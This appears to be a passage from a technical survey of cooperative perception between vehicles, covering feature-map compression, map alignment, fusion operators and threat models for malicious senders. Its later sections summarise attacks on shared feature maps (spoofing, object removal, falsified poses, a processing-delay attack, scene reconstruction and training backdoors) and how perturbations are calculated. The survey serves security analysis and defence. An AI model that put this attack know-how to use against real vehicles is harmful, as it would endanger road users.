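A sender can score each cell by multiplying its own confidence by one minus the receiver's. In an example with three cells, the first contains a car that only the sender can see, with confidence 0.9 at the sender and 0.1 at the receiver, so it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The second contains a car that both vehicles can see, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.9, and scores 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The third is empty road, with confidence 0.05 at both, and scores 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. If there is room for only one cell, the sender picks the first. If it ranked cells by its own confidence alone, it would send the second, which contains a car the receiver has already found.

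The receiver then fuses the messages with attention, multiplying each sender's attention weight in a cell by that sender's confidence there. The bandwidth budget only changes how many of the top-ranked cells a sender transmits, so the same trained model works at different bandwidths.

Where2comm's abstract reports better results on OPV2V than the fusion models V2X-ViT and DiscoNet, with more than 100,000 times less communication. That comparison used camera data, and selecting cells from lidar maps has since needed much larger messages. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on DAIR-V2X, Where2comm scored 0.748 at AP@0.5 and 0.583 at AP@0.7 with an 8 MB message containing the whole map. Yazgan and colleagues ran it at 2.4 MB and got 0.72 and 0.57. When they kept its fusion step but replaced its messages with plain codebook indices, the scores were 0.70 and 0.53 at 4.6 KB. Their own message format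 raised the scores to 0.72 and 0.58 at 1.9 KB. Selecting cells is evidently not enough to shrink a message to a few kilobytes if each selected cell still takes up a kilobyte.

A request also takes time and bandwidth. At one byte per cell, a request covering 8,448 cells is 8.4 KB, and it adds a radio transmission before the sender can reply. Yazgan and colleagues consider such exchanges a poor match for V2X radio, where vehicles mostly broadcast a message once to anyone in range.

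An experiment in *Where Demand Meets Supply* (Yan, 2026) suggests that the request may add little. Yan trained a system that ranks cells by the product of two learned maps, one of the ego vehicle's demand and one of the collaborator's supply. With 64 cells per sender on OPV2V, AP@0.7 was 0.8081, compared with 0.8068 when ranking by supply alone and 0.6133 when ranking by demand alone, which was about the same as no cooperation. Even with the demand map, half of the selected cells fell on vehicles that the ego vehicle could already see.

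The likely reason is that a sender in OPV2V can fit most of what it sees into 64 cells without being selective. The dataset averages about 20 labelled vehicles per frame, and a car covers only a few cells. Requests should matter more in dense traffic or with a smaller budget, and Yan does find that the advantage grows as the budget shrinks. However, Yan's byte count leaves out the demand map, which a sender would need to rank its cells this way.

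The order of operations also affects the size of the message sent. If a network applies a 3×3 convolution after selecting cells, each selected cell spreads into its eight neighbours and the message can grow ninefold. A few such layers fill the whole map. Yan avoids this by selecting cells last. When Yan retrained the system with selection before the convolution, AP@0.7 on V2XSet fell from 0.746 to 0.711, and the map was no longer sparse. Published message sizes are therefore worth checking against the bytes that actually leave the vehicle.

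### Accuracy at a few kilobytes

Yazgan and colleagues combine a codebook with patch selection. Every message contains a coarse version of the whole map, at a quarter of the resolution in each direction, which takes about 0.29 KB. The sender fills the remaining space with full-resolution patches of 16 by 16 cells, at 198 bytes each, choosing those that should help detection most. On DAIR-V2X, a limit of 2 KB leaves room for eight of the 24 patches.

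Both this system and Yan's have results at several message sizes from a single design:

| System and dataset | Message per sender | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazgan and colleagues, DAIR-V2X (real) | 0.29 KB (coarse map only) | 0.645 | 0.554 |
| | 1 KB | 0.706 | 0.588 |
| | 2 KB | 0.736 | 0.604 |
| | 3 KB | 0.738 | 0.605 |
| Yan, OPV2V (simulated) | 16 KiB | 0.864 | 0.753 |
| | 32 KiB | 0.891 | 0.789 |
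| | 64 KiB | 0.903 | 0.808 |
| | 256 KiB | 0.909 | 0.815 |
| | 1,024 KiB | 0.911 | 0.817 |

Each curve flattens early. Going from 1 to 2 KB raises AP@0.5 by three points in the upper half of the table, but going from 2 to 3 KB adds almost nothing. The curve for Yan's system flattens at a size about 30 times larger, mainly because the system sends its selected cells uncompressed.

These are other recent results on DAIR-V2X, for comparison. InfoCom and mmCooper are also low-bandwidth designs. CoSDH is the hybrid of boxes and features that did best over the limited radio link in the CooperScene tests.

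| Method | KB per sender | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSDH, original setting | 175 | 0.77 | 0.60 | Yazgan and colleagues |
| CodeFilling | 28 | 0.75 | 0.59 | Zeng and colleagues |
| V2X-DSC | 10 | 0.76 | 0.60 | Zeng and colleagues |
| CoSDH, reduced | 4.6 | 0.67 | 0.54 | Yazgan and colleagues |
| mmCooper | 3.8 | 0.70 | 0.57 | Yazgan and colleagues |
| InfoCom | 2.3 | 0.66 | 0.55 | Yazgan and colleagues |
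| Coarse map plus patches | 1.9 | 0.74 | 0.60 | Yazgan and colleagues |

On these figures, feature sharing now fits the radio capacity measured in CooperScene, where three vehicles sending at once had roughly 3 to 9 KB each per frame. The coarse-plus-patches message is well below this limit, and V2X-DSC's 10 KB message fits if only one vehicle is sending.

The rankings are less reliable than the sizes. CodeFilling scored almost the same in both teams' tests, but CoSDH scored only 0.57 and 0.37 when Yan gave it 64 KiB, well below what Yazgan and colleagues got with 4.6 KB on the same dataset. The papers differ in labels, detection range and training, so small gaps between them mean little. Cooperation under a tight data limit can still make precise box placement worse on real data. In Yan's tests on DAIR-V2X, a vehicle alone scored 0.437 at AP@0.7, and early fusion, late fusion, V2X-ViT and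 CoSDH all scored lower at 64 KiB. Yan's own system scored just one point higher than the vehicle alone.

### Aligning the maps

The ego vehicle places a received map in its own coordinates using the two poses. Let t₀ and θ₀ be the ego vehicle's position and heading, let tᵢ and θᵢ be the sender's, and let Rot(θ) be a rotation by θ. A point p in the ego vehicle's coordinates lies at

q = Rot(−θᵢ) [Rot(θ₀) p + t₀ − tᵢ]

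in the sender's. The software works backwards like this, from each ego cell to a place in the sender's grid, so that no ego cell gets skipped. The point q rarely falls on the centre of a cell, so the software takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones, which is called bilinear interpolation. Where q falls outside the sender's map, it fills the cell with zeros, and V2X-ViT adds a mask so that the fusion step ignores them.

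Some systems align the data before encoding it. In OPV2V, Xu and colleagues have each sender first move its raw points into the ego vehicle's coordinates, which avoids the slight blur from interpolation. But the sender then needs the ego vehicle's pose in advance and has to run its encoder again for every receiver, whereas it could broadcast a map in its own coordinates once.

### Fusing the maps

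The simplest fusion operator is F-Cooper's cell-wise maximum. For each cell and each channel, the ego vehicle keeps the largest number that any vehicle supplied:

h = max(f₀, f₁, …, fₙ).

It needs no training of its own, handles any number of senders and gives the same result whatever their order. It assumes that a larger number means stronger evidence and that all senders use the same scale.

V2VNet treats the vehicles as nodes in a graph. Each vehicle averages the aligned messages from its neighbours, leaving out areas they don't cover, and a learned update rule combines the average with its own map. The vehicles can repeat this for several rounds. Averaging reduces random noise, but it assumes that all senders are about equally informative in a given cell. If one vehicle clearly sees a car that is hidden from several others, averaging may weaken the evidence for that car.

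Attention lets the weights vary. In AttFuse, the operator that Xu and colleagues introduced with OPV2V, the vectors for the same cell from all vehicles are compared with the ego vehicle's vector. In its simplest form, the weight of sender j is

wⱼ = exp(f₀·fⱼ / √C) / Σₖ exp(f₀·fₖ / √C),

where C is the number of channels, the dot denotes the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the sum in the denominator includes the ego vehicle. The weights add up to 1, and the fused vector is Σ wⱼfⱼ. This assumes that a vector which matches the ego vehicle's, or is simply large, deserves more weight, and that all vehicles encode the world in the same way.

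V2X-ViT drops part of that last assumption. A roadside lidar sits higher than a car's and scans the scene from a different angle, so Xu and colleagues give vehicles and roadside units separate learned parameters. They also insert a different matrix into the dot product for each of the four pairings of sender and receiver type. The model still assumes that agents of the same type carry the same sensors. A further step compares each cell with nearby cells, in windows of several sizes, so that the model can still use evidence misplaced by a cell or two.

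Zeng and colleagues tested several of these with the same PointPillars encoder. The table gives AP@0.5 with full, uncompressed maps and with their learned codec inserted before the fusion step.

| Fusion | DAIR-V2X, full / codec | OPV2V, full / codec | V2X-Real, full / codec |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Cooper (maximum) | 0.567 / 0.737 | 0.825 / 0.938 | 0.324 / 0.420 |
| AttFuse | 0.652 / 0.729 | 0.899 / 0.933 | 0.391 / 0.406 |
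| V2X-ViT | 0.686 / 0.701 | 0.930 / 0.947 | 0.400 / 0.396 |

With full maps, the more elaborate operators do better than the plain maximum on all three datasets, but with the codec, the plain maximum does better on the two real datasets. Zeng and colleagues' complete system also fuses with a maximum, at several resolutions, and it outscored everything in the table.

Compression can't add information, so it can't by itself explain F-Cooper's 17-point gain on DAIR-V2X. The codec also includes extra trained layers and gives the decoder access to the ego vehicle's map. These probably clean up the incoming features and put them on a common scale, which max pooling needs to work well. Much of attention's lead in older benchmarks may therefore come from cleaning and rescaling features rather than from weighting senders well. The two approaches can also be combined. Mehr and colleagues added attention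 to a max-pooling system and improved its results on SimBEV2X.

### One cell from sender to detection

To illustrate the steps together, suppose that each cell holds four numbers instead of 256, that a car hidden from the ego vehicle occupies one cell, and that all vehicles are honest. The numbers are invented, as is the assumption that the first two are evidence for a car.

Vehicle B compresses its feature map before sending it. The car that B sees lies across two cells of the map, which hold (1.8, 2.2, 0.1, 0.3) and (1.0, 1.4, 0.5, 0.3). B's encoder averages the numbers in pairs and sends (2.0, 0.2) and (1.2, 0.4), half the original size. The ego vehicle expands these to (2.0, 2.0, 0.2, 0.2) and (1.2, 1.2, 0.4, 0.4). This loses the differences within each pair, such as that between 1.8 and 2.2, but the first two numbers in each cell are still higher than the last two.

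**Alignment.** In metres, the ego vehicle is at (0, 0) facing east, and B is at (40, 8) facing west. The ego cell in question is at (24, 4), which is (−16, −4) relative to B. Rotating this by 180° into B's frame gives (16, 4), so the point is 16 m ahead of B and 4 m to its left. With cells 1.6 m wide, that is 10 cells ahead and 2.5 to the left, exactly halfway between B's two cells. Interpolation gives their average, (1.6, 1.6, 0.3, 0.3).

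**Attention.** The ego vehicle's vector is weak, at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2). Vehicle C has a partial view and, after alignment, supplies (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2). The dot product of each vehicle's vector with the ego vehicle's, divided by √4 = 2, is 0.20 for the ego vehicle, 0.70 for B and 0.36 for C. The formula turns these into weights of 0.26, 0.43 and 0.31. The first number of the fused vector is then 0.26 × 0.4 + 0.43 × 1.6 + 0.31 × 0.8, or about 1.04.

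In this example, the detection head multiplies the first number by 4, subtracts 3 and applies the standard logistic function to map the result to a value between 0 and 1.

| | First number | Confidence that a car is there |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle alone | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Attention | 1.04 | 0.76 |
| Maximum | 1.60 | 0.97 |

The previously missed car is found with any of the operators. The maximum gives the highest confidence because it passes on B's evidence at full strength, but it would pass on any mistake of B's in the same way.

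### Position errors and late messages

Suppose B's reported position is off by 0.8 m to one side. The ego vehicle then reads B's map half a cell off and gets (1.2, 1.2, 0.4, 0.4) instead of the average. The confidence under attention falls from 0.76 to 0.60, and some of the missing evidence appears in the neighbouring cell. The detector may then draw the box in the wrong place or draw two boxes.

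A heading error displaces objects more the farther they are from the sender. At 70 m, an error of 0.5° moves an object by 0.6 m, and an error of 2° moves it by 2.4 m, or one and a half cells. The positioning unit that Xu and colleagues specify for the cars in OPV2V has an error of 20 mm in position and 2° in heading, so heading would be by far the larger problem.

Even small position and heading errors substantially reduced detection accuracy in tests. When Yazgan and colleagues added random errors with standard deviations of 0.5 m and 0.5° on DAIR-V2X, their system's AP@0.5 fell from 0.74 to about 0.65. Full-size maps and uniform codebooks gave higher accuracy without added errors but were more sensitive to misalignment than very sparse messages. *Where2comm* reports drone tests in which V2VNet did worse than a drone working alone once the position error exceeded 0.4 m.

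Several systems allow for such errors by reading features from more than one location. V2X-ViT does this with windows, while Yan's fusion step learns which eight points to read around the expected position. Replacing these points with a fixed grid lowered AP@0.7 on V2XSet from 0.746 to 0.642, a larger drop than from removing any other component except cooperation itself. The fixed grid did worse at every level of position error, and the gap widened at the largest one, 0.6 m and 3°.

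Delay causes two kinds of misalignment. The sender and the ego vehicle have moved since the sender captured its data, which the ego vehicle can correct for if it knows both poses and the time of capture. Other traffic has also moved, and rotating or shifting the whole map cannot correct for that. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 m in 200 milliseconds, nearly two cells. V2X-ViT gives the network the age of each message, encoded as sine and cosine values, so that it can learn how much to weight or adjust old features.

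A delay of one scan lowered the accuracy of feature sharing on the real roads of V2V4Real. On OPV2V, Yazgan and colleagues' system, which had no component to compensate for movement, dropped from 0.955 with no delay to 0.834 at 200 milliseconds. Accuracy with full-size maps also fell sharply in the same test. When Yan delayed a single collaborator by 500 milliseconds, the longest delay tested, CoSDH scored below a vehicle with no cooperation.

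A late message can be worse than none, so the ego vehicle needs to discard data older than a set maximum age. On links as slow as CooperScene's, it would do so often.

### Missing data

A 64 KiB map needs about 47 packets of 1,400 bytes. If the radio loses 1% of packets at random and doesn't resend them, the whole map arrives 62% of the time. A 1.9 KB message needs two packets and arrives whole 98% of the time. At the 38% loss rate that Wu and colleagues measured in CooperScene, even the two-packet message would usually be incomplete.

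How the ego vehicle handles the gaps strongly affects detection accuracy, because a neural network can treat a block of zeros as a real observation. Yazgan and colleagues tested this by removing the coarse map from their message and spending the full 1 KB on patches, which left large areas with no data. Filling those areas with zeros gave an AP@0.5 of 0.360. Adding a mask that marked them as missing raised it to 0.663, and the normal message with its coarse map scored 0.706. These gaps were part of the design, but lost packets leave a receiver with the same problem. The receiver should track which cells are missing, and training should include examples with gaps.

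The message format also affects how much data one lost packet makes unusable. Entropy coding packs the indices into a continuous stream, so a gap can make everything after it unreadable. In the coarse-plus-patches format, each patch has its own coordinates and checksum, so the receiver can still use the patches that arrive.

Losing a whole message is easier to handle, since the ego vehicle just fuses fewer maps. In another test on OPV2V, Yazgan and colleagues varied each sender's budget from frame to frame among 0, 1 and 2 KB. At 0 KB, the sender transmitted nothing. AP@0.5 was 0.920, compared with 0.955 when every sender always had 2 KB.

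### Different encoders

So far, the vehicles have all used the same encoder. If B's encoder came from another manufacturer, it might put evidence for a car in its last two channels, and B's vector in the example would arrive as (0.3, 0.3, 1.6, 1.6). The detection head would then find little sign of a car, even though B's report is accurate and perfectly aligned. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) lists differences between encoders in what the channels mean, the grid resolution and the typical size of the numbers, and concludes that direct fusion fails without a learned translation step.

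With a shared feature space, ten encoders don't need 90 pairwise adapters, because each encoder only has to match one common standard. HEAL creates such a space by training a base model, including its fusion step and detection head, and then freezing it. The maker of a new type of vehicle trains only that vehicle's encoder, using the frozen base model to score the results, until its maps work as well as possible with the existing fusion step. Adding nine more encoders takes nine rounds of training, but vehicles already on the road need no changes and receivers don't have to translate the maps.

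HEAL requires a manufacturer to train an encoder specially for sharing. STAMP leaves the original encoder unchanged and adds two small networks, an adapter that converts outgoing maps to the shared format and a reverter that converts incoming ones back. Ten encoders therefore need 20 small networks. CodeFilling uses a common codebook as the shared format, so it handles compression and translation in one step. In GenComm, the sender transmits only two numbers per cell, and the receiver generates a full map from them with a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images. Much of the detail in that map must come from the receiver's training rather than the sender's sensors.

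These methods can work well in simulation. On OPV2V-H, a version of OPV2V with mixed sensors, Wang and colleagues measured an AP@0.5 of 0.866 for HEAL and 0.899 for STAMP with no attack. These figures don't show which method is better, because HEAL had the harder task of combining a lidar car with a camera car, while STAMP combined two cars with different lidars.

A shared feature space also has to stay fixed. If the owner of the base model retrains it to improve detection, every manufacturer has to retrain its encoder or adapter to match. Until they all do, vehicles with the old and new versions will misread each other's maps. Each message should therefore include its feature-space version, so that a receiver can reject messages it can't interpret.

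## Drawing up the threat model for shared feature maps

A malicious sender can report its encoder version, timestamp and pose correctly and still send a false feature map. A threat model sets out who might do this, what the attacker controls and knows, and what they want to achieve. Published results depend heavily on these assumptions. An attack that nearly always succeeds may rely on information that a real attacker wouldn't have, and a defence may work only if most senders are honest.

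### Who the attacker is

Most studies assume the attacker is an insider whose vehicle takes part in cooperative perception with valid credentials. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker physical control of at least one such vehicle. The attacker can tamper with its sensors, change its software and send any data, but can't break the encryption or take over every vehicle nearby.

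An outsider has no credentials and has to work through the radio channel, the positioning signals or the road itself. Jamming the radio does limited damage. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ego vehicle that receives no messages still has its own sensors, so it sees less but nothing false enters its results. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes a subtler attack, in which the outsider changes the physical scene so that an honest vehicle's perception disagrees with the other vehicles' and the defence then distrusts the honest vehicle. The attacker needs to know the perception model and the defence in advance, but doesn't tamper with any vehicle or message.

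Studies also differ on how many senders they assume are malicious. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) assumes one, while *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) allows any number up to all but one of the vehicles. Zhang and colleagues consider it too expensive for an attacker to control every vehicle around a victim on a busy road. That is reasonable if the attacker has to acquire the vehicles one by one, but a software flaw shared by a whole fleet could let the attacker control many at once. On a quiet road with a single collaborator, the attacker needs to control only that vehicle. If a vehicle can hold several valid credentials at once, one attacker can also pose as several senders.

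In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding a second attacker raised the attack's success rate by only about 2% to 5%. Extra attackers have more effect on the defence, because malicious senders can back up each other's false data, which He and colleagues call a pseudo-consensus.

The attacker has to finish its false map before the ego vehicle fuses the current frame, so it can't wait to see what the other vehicles send. Tu and colleagues, who published the first attack on shared feature maps in 2021, assumed the attacker had access to all of that data. Zhang and colleagues' attacker prepares its map with data from the previous frame instead. Wang and colleagues don't assume that the attacker receives every message the ego vehicle receives. A collaborator on the far side of the ego vehicle may be out of the attacker's radio range, so the attacker may not know which other maps the ego vehicle will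 fuse.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, assume that the attacker knows the perception model but not the tracking, prediction or planning software. To cause a particular manoeuvre, the attacker therefore has to guess how these later stages will react.

### What signatures and trusted hardware can do

A digital signature shows which credential holder sent a message and that nobody altered it afterwards. A certificate shows that an authority admitted that holder to the network. Neither shows that the feature map matches the road. A vehicle signs the message only after scanning the scene, encoding the scan and compressing the map, so an insider can alter the data before signing, and the ego vehicle then receives a false map with a valid signature. Redmill and Srinivasan point out that certified vehicles can also falsify object messages.

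Signatures are still necessary. They keep outsiders from joining and stop one vehicle from altering another's messages. They also let the ego vehicle link successive messages to the same sender, which it must do if it keeps a trust score for each sender. Signed messages also provide evidence for revoking a certificate.

Trusted hardware could protect the feature map earlier, while the car encodes, compresses and signs it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that runs approved code and can prove to others which code it ran. If all three steps took place inside it, an attacker who controlled the rest of the car's software could not simply add a perturbation to the finished map. Zhang and colleagues see some potential in this, but warn that such hardware is difficult to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from traces such as timing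 or power use.

The protection also covers data only once they enter the protected area. An attacker could feed false laser points to a genuine encoder unless the lidar signed its output too. Signing would not stop someone from placing a misleading object on the road, which the lidar would record accurately.

Forcing the attacker to tamper with the sensor data instead of the feature map might still help. Zhang and colleagues found that false laser points passed through the normal encoder were much less effective against intermediate fusion than direct changes to the feature map, because the honest vehicles' maps outweighed them. They didn't test this with trusted hardware, and the benefit would probably be smaller where no honest vehicle had a good view.

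### What changes when the message is a feature map

Feature maps are harder to check for physical plausibility than point clouds or boxes. A false point cloud has to fit the geometry of a lidar, with realistic point density, one return per laser beam in these systems, and empty shadows behind objects. A false box needs a plausible size and position. Feature values have normal ranges, but no simple physical rule connects them to a scene. Zhang and colleagues therefore let their attacker change feature values by any amount within the normal range, in a 5 m square around the target.

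Wang and colleagues criticise that attack for needing large changes that a simple range check would catch. A range check wouldn't catch values that stay within the normal range, although a check for unusual combinations of values might. The ego vehicle can also run its detection head on each sender's map separately and examine the resulting boxes, but this requires extra computation for each sender.

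A feature map also gives the attacker a direct route for calculating its changes. Fusion and detection are mostly differentiable, so the attacker can work out how each number in its message affects a detection score s. For small changes δₖ,

change in s ≈ Σ gₖδₖ,

where gₖ is the gradient for number k. If no number may change by more than ε, the largest possible change in the score is ε Σ|gₖ|. With N numbers that all have gradients of the same strength g, that comes to εgN. Random changes of the same size partly cancel out and typically produce only εg√N. For a car covering nine cells with 256 numbers each, N is 2,304, so the calculated change has about 48 times the effect of a random one. Real gradients vary and the approximation fails for larger changes, but this is why a perturbation can be small and still work. With raw lidar data, grouping the points into pillars interrupts the gradient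 calculation, so attackers need less direct methods.

A participant that receives and fuses maps has the fusion step and the detection head as well as the shared encoder, so it usually has the whole model it needs for this calculation. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker could recover a model from vehicle hardware, software updates or diagnostic ports, or get one through a supplier leak.

Using different or secret models helps only partly. Lin and colleagues found that perturbations made for one model often worked poorly on models with a different structure, but those developed on several substitute models worked on unseen ones without any trial inputs. A threat model should therefore assume white-box access by default and treat secrecy as an extra obstacle.

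Attention can increase the influence of a false message, because the sender chooses the numbers that determine the message's weight. In the earlier worked example, vehicle B could see a car that was hidden from the ego vehicle. Suppose a malicious sender takes the place of vehicle C. If it sends (0, 0, 0.2, 0.2), which describes an empty cell, its message gets a weight of 0.24, and the detector still finds the car with a confidence of 0.62. If it sends (0, 5, 0.2, 0.2), the weight rises to 0.47 and the confidence falls to 0.37. The detection head ignores the second number, so raising it only draws weight away from B. A value of 5 would be easy to spot here, but with 256 numbers per cell, many small changes could have the same effect.

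He and colleagues point out that Where2comm, which chooses cells by confidence, is more likely to send false evidence that has high confidence and then gives it more weight on arrival. Sending fewer cells saves bandwidth, but it also weakens security because the ego vehicle has fewer cells to compare with other views.

### What the ego vehicle can't check

*Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits the verification asymmetry, the ego vehicle's inability to check messages about areas it can't see. The attacker sends a false map that agrees with the ego vehicle's view where the vehicle can check it, and concentrates the harmful changes elsewhere.

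Other honest vehicles can cover some of these blind spots. Zhang and colleagues simulated three to five connected vehicles and found that the honest ones together could see 99.9% of the area within 10 m of the victim and 95.6% within 30 m. They conclude that an attacker has very little chance of hiding its changes at a distance that matters for safety.

The remaining 4.4% is still not negligible. If the figure refers to the full circle, it amounts to about 124 m², and the paper estimates that a fake vehicle affects about 10 m². A share of the total area also gives no extra weight to the places that matter most, such as the hidden approach road at the T-junction.

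Zhang, Zhang and Mao doubt that blind-spot attacks cause much danger. Blind spots usually lie behind nearby objects, so the affected area tends to be some distance away, often several lanes over. In their example, the nearest false detection was more than 20 m from the victim. This is a fair objection to judging an attack only by how well it avoids detection, but distance doesn't guarantee safety, since a car at 50 km/h covers 20 m in 1.4 seconds.

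The ego vehicle also needs to know what each sender could see. If a sender reports nothing in an area, the area may be empty or the sender's view may be blocked. Some systems have senders declare their fields of view to distinguish the two cases, but *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* assumes that an attacker can falsify those declarations too. A malicious sender could then claim that it couldn't see a car it had left out.

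### Spoofing and removal at the three levels

Zhang and colleagues' study remains the most direct comparison of attacks on early, intermediate and late fusion, though it predates the newer attacks on attention and blind spots. The study used 300 simulated scenarios from OPV2V for spoofing and 300 for removal. Each scenario had one attacker, one victim and a target within 30 m of the victim. Spoofing counted as successful if any predicted box overlapped the target location, and removal did if none overlapped it.

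| Fusion | What the attacker changed | Spoofing success | Removal success | Change in AP away from the target (spoofing / removal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Laser points | 86.0% | 87.3% | −0.4% / −0.5% |
| Intermediate | Feature map | 90.0% | 99.3% | −2.0% / −3.9% |
| Late | List of boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% | 0 / 0 |

Late fusion resists attacks that hide real objects because the ego vehicle pools the boxes from every vehicle. A malicious sender can leave a car out of its own list, but if an honest vehicle detects the car, its box normally survives. In early fusion, the attacker's false points can obscure the shape of a real object. In intermediate fusion, the attacker's feature values mix with those from honest vehicles in the same cell before the detector runs.

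FPV-RCNN, one of the feature-sharing models that Zhang and colleagues tested, supports this explanation. Its second stage merges candidate boxes much as late fusion does, and objects were hard to remove from its results. Feature sharing can therefore gain some of this resistance if the system also keeps each vehicle's detections separate until a late stage.

The 0.3% figure needs some care, however, because the late-fusion attack was simple. Zhang, Zhang and Mao note that a malicious sender can instead send a shifted copy of a real box with a higher confidence score, and non-maximum suppression will then delete the correct box. The removal test would still count the car as detected if the shifted box overlapped the car's true location.

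Averaging boxes with weights based on their stated uncertainty, as Redmill and Srinivasan do, would give an attacker a similar opening if the system accepted those uncertainties unchecked. If an honest vehicle reports a standard deviation of 0.5 m for a position and an attacker claims 0.1 m, the attacker's estimate gets 96% of the weight. The system should therefore set a realistic minimum for the uncertainty that any sender can claim.

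Feature sharing and box sharing are vulnerable to different attacks, which a single ranking of their security would hide. Intermediate fusion was the most vulnerable to removal, which could lead a car to drive into something it had missed. Late fusion was the most vulnerable to spoofing, which could make a car brake for an object that wasn't there, and the attacker needed no model, no gradients and hardly any computing power. The feature-map attack needed white-box access and took 89 milliseconds per frame on a computer with a graphics processor. Its success hardly depended on the attacker's distance from the target, whereas the early-fusion attack worked best at close range.

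A defensive check also gave similar results at every level. Zhang and colleagues compared the final boxes with maps of the space that vehicles saw as free or occupied, and detected between 81% and 84% of the attacks. This range excludes late-fusion removal attacks, which almost never worked.

### False positions, delay, privacy and backdoors

An attacker can falsify the pose without changing the feature map, so that the ego vehicle puts accurate data in the wrong place. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on OPV2V in *AdvGPS*, using errors of at most about 1.1 m in each horizontal direction, small enough to pass for normal GPS error. They calculated the false poses on a substitute model and applied them to the collaborators' messages. AP@0.5 for five fusion methods fell from 0.90–0.93 to 0.30–0.50, below the 0.557 that the ego vehicle scored without cooperation.

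In the AdvGPS results, random position errors left AP between 0.53 and 0.66, and calculated errors within the same limits lowered it by a further 0.15 to 0.23. These results don't quite support the objection by Wang, Muller and colleagues that the damage was only slightly greater than that from random noise. But random errors accounted for more than 60% of the total loss with every method, so much of the weakness is ordinary sensitivity to misalignment. Better positioning would let the ego vehicle set a tighter limit on plausible errors, leaving an attacker less room.

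A false map can also slow the ego vehicle's processing. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) made the detector produce a large number of candidate boxes. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes in pairs, so its workload grows with the square of their number. With one fusion method, the average number of candidates rose from 44 to 1,236, which raises the maximum number of pairs from about 950 to 763,000. Processing recorded data on a computer from a test vehicle took more than three seconds per frame. Defences that examine the final detections can't help until those detections arrive. A limit on candidate boxes and a deadline for falling back to the ego vehicle's own detections would address the delay directly, though the limit has to leave room for real objects in dense traffic.

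For privacy, the threat model needs a different kind of attacker, a receiver that sends nothing false but tries to recover the original scene from the feature maps it receives. Encryption doesn't protect against this attacker, because the receiver is entitled to read the messages. Early work assumed that feature maps would hide the scene, and *UpCycling* (2022) concluded from a reconstruction test that accurate recovery from deep features was impossible. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) overturned that conclusion with *ConcreTizer*, a method that first works out which small blocks of space contained a laser point, rather than estimating point coordinates directly. Object detectors run on the restored scenes kept 75.5% to 87.0% of their original accuracy on KITTI and 62.6% to 75.7% on Waymo, two real driving datasets.

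The method needs the encoder's parameters, which participants with a shared model already have. Kim and colleagues tested it on single-vehicle encoders rather than on compressed cooperative messages, and a message of a few kilobytes may reveal much less. In their tests, obscuring the data by randomly rotating the point cloud cut detection accuracy by more than half, even at the mildest setting of 1°.

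Evidence from shared camera features is weaker. *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed camera images from BEV features on OPV2V and reports that details such as a vehicle's type and colour could be recognised. The images scored only 0.352 on a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical. Adding a network that hides visual detail lowered the score to 0.347, with almost no loss of accuracy in labelling the scene. A measure of how realistic the images looked changed more, but neither measure tests whether someone could still identify a particular car.

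A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a chosen trigger. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the movements of other vehicles to trigger a backdoor in a driving system. That system did not use cooperative perception, so the result shows only that traffic can act as a trigger. The risk to shared feature maps is still an inference, but a common base model such as HEAL's would be an attractive target because every manufacturer builds on it.

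### Questions a threat model must answer

- Does the attacker have valid credentials, and can one vehicle hold several at once?
- Where can it interfere: the physical scene, the sensors, the feature map, the pose and timestamp, or the training data?
- How many senders can be malicious, can they coordinate, and how many honest ones does the defence need?
- How much of the perception model does the attacker know? If participants share a model, the safe answer is all of it.
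- Which other vehicles' messages can it receive, how old are they, and how much time does it have to respond?
- How large can its changes be, and does the ego vehicle enforce that limit or does it exist only in the experiment?
- Does it want to add, remove or move an object, slow the ego vehicle down, discredit an honest sender, or collect private data?
- How close is the target to the ego vehicle's path, and which honest vehicles can see it?
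- Which claims does the ego vehicle accept without checking, including a sender's position, field of view, confidence and uncertainty?
- What does the ego vehicle do if it rejects a message or runs out of processing time?
- Who trains and updates the shared model, and how do participants check a new version?
- What can an authorised receiver reconstruct from the messages, and how long can it keep them?

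## Measuring what one malicious feature map can do

To test robustness, researchers replay recorded driving scenes, replace one collaborator's feature map with a false one and compare the ego vehicle's detections with and without the attack. These tests have become steadily more realistic since 2021. The ego vehicle's two natural protections, the presence of many honest vehicles and differences between neural networks, have turned out weaker than early results suggested.

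### Setting up the test

The experimenter has to decide what the attacker knows about the victim's model and, separately, which messages the attacker receives. White-box access gives the worst case. In a transfer test, the attacker develops its perturbation on a substitute model, and the experimenter tries it on a different one. In both kinds of test, the attacker's information should be no fresher than it would be on the road, and it should not include the true positions of the surrounding objects, which some published attacks take as input.

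Perturbation limits are hard to compare between papers because one encoder may produce much larger numbers than another, so the same ε can mean different things. It helps to check how much damage random noise of the permitted size does. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that noise within their limit had no effect on detection, so the harm came from how the attacker chose its changes. HetPoison, a 2026 attack by Wang and colleagues on vehicles with different encoders, has a looser limit. Each number may change by as much as the size of the ego vehicle's own number in the same place, or by the map's average if that is larger. Noise of that size lowered the STAMP system's AP@0.5 from 0.899 to 0.716, and noise 1.5 times as large lowered it to 0.342, so an attacker would need little skill to do serious damage at the larger limit.

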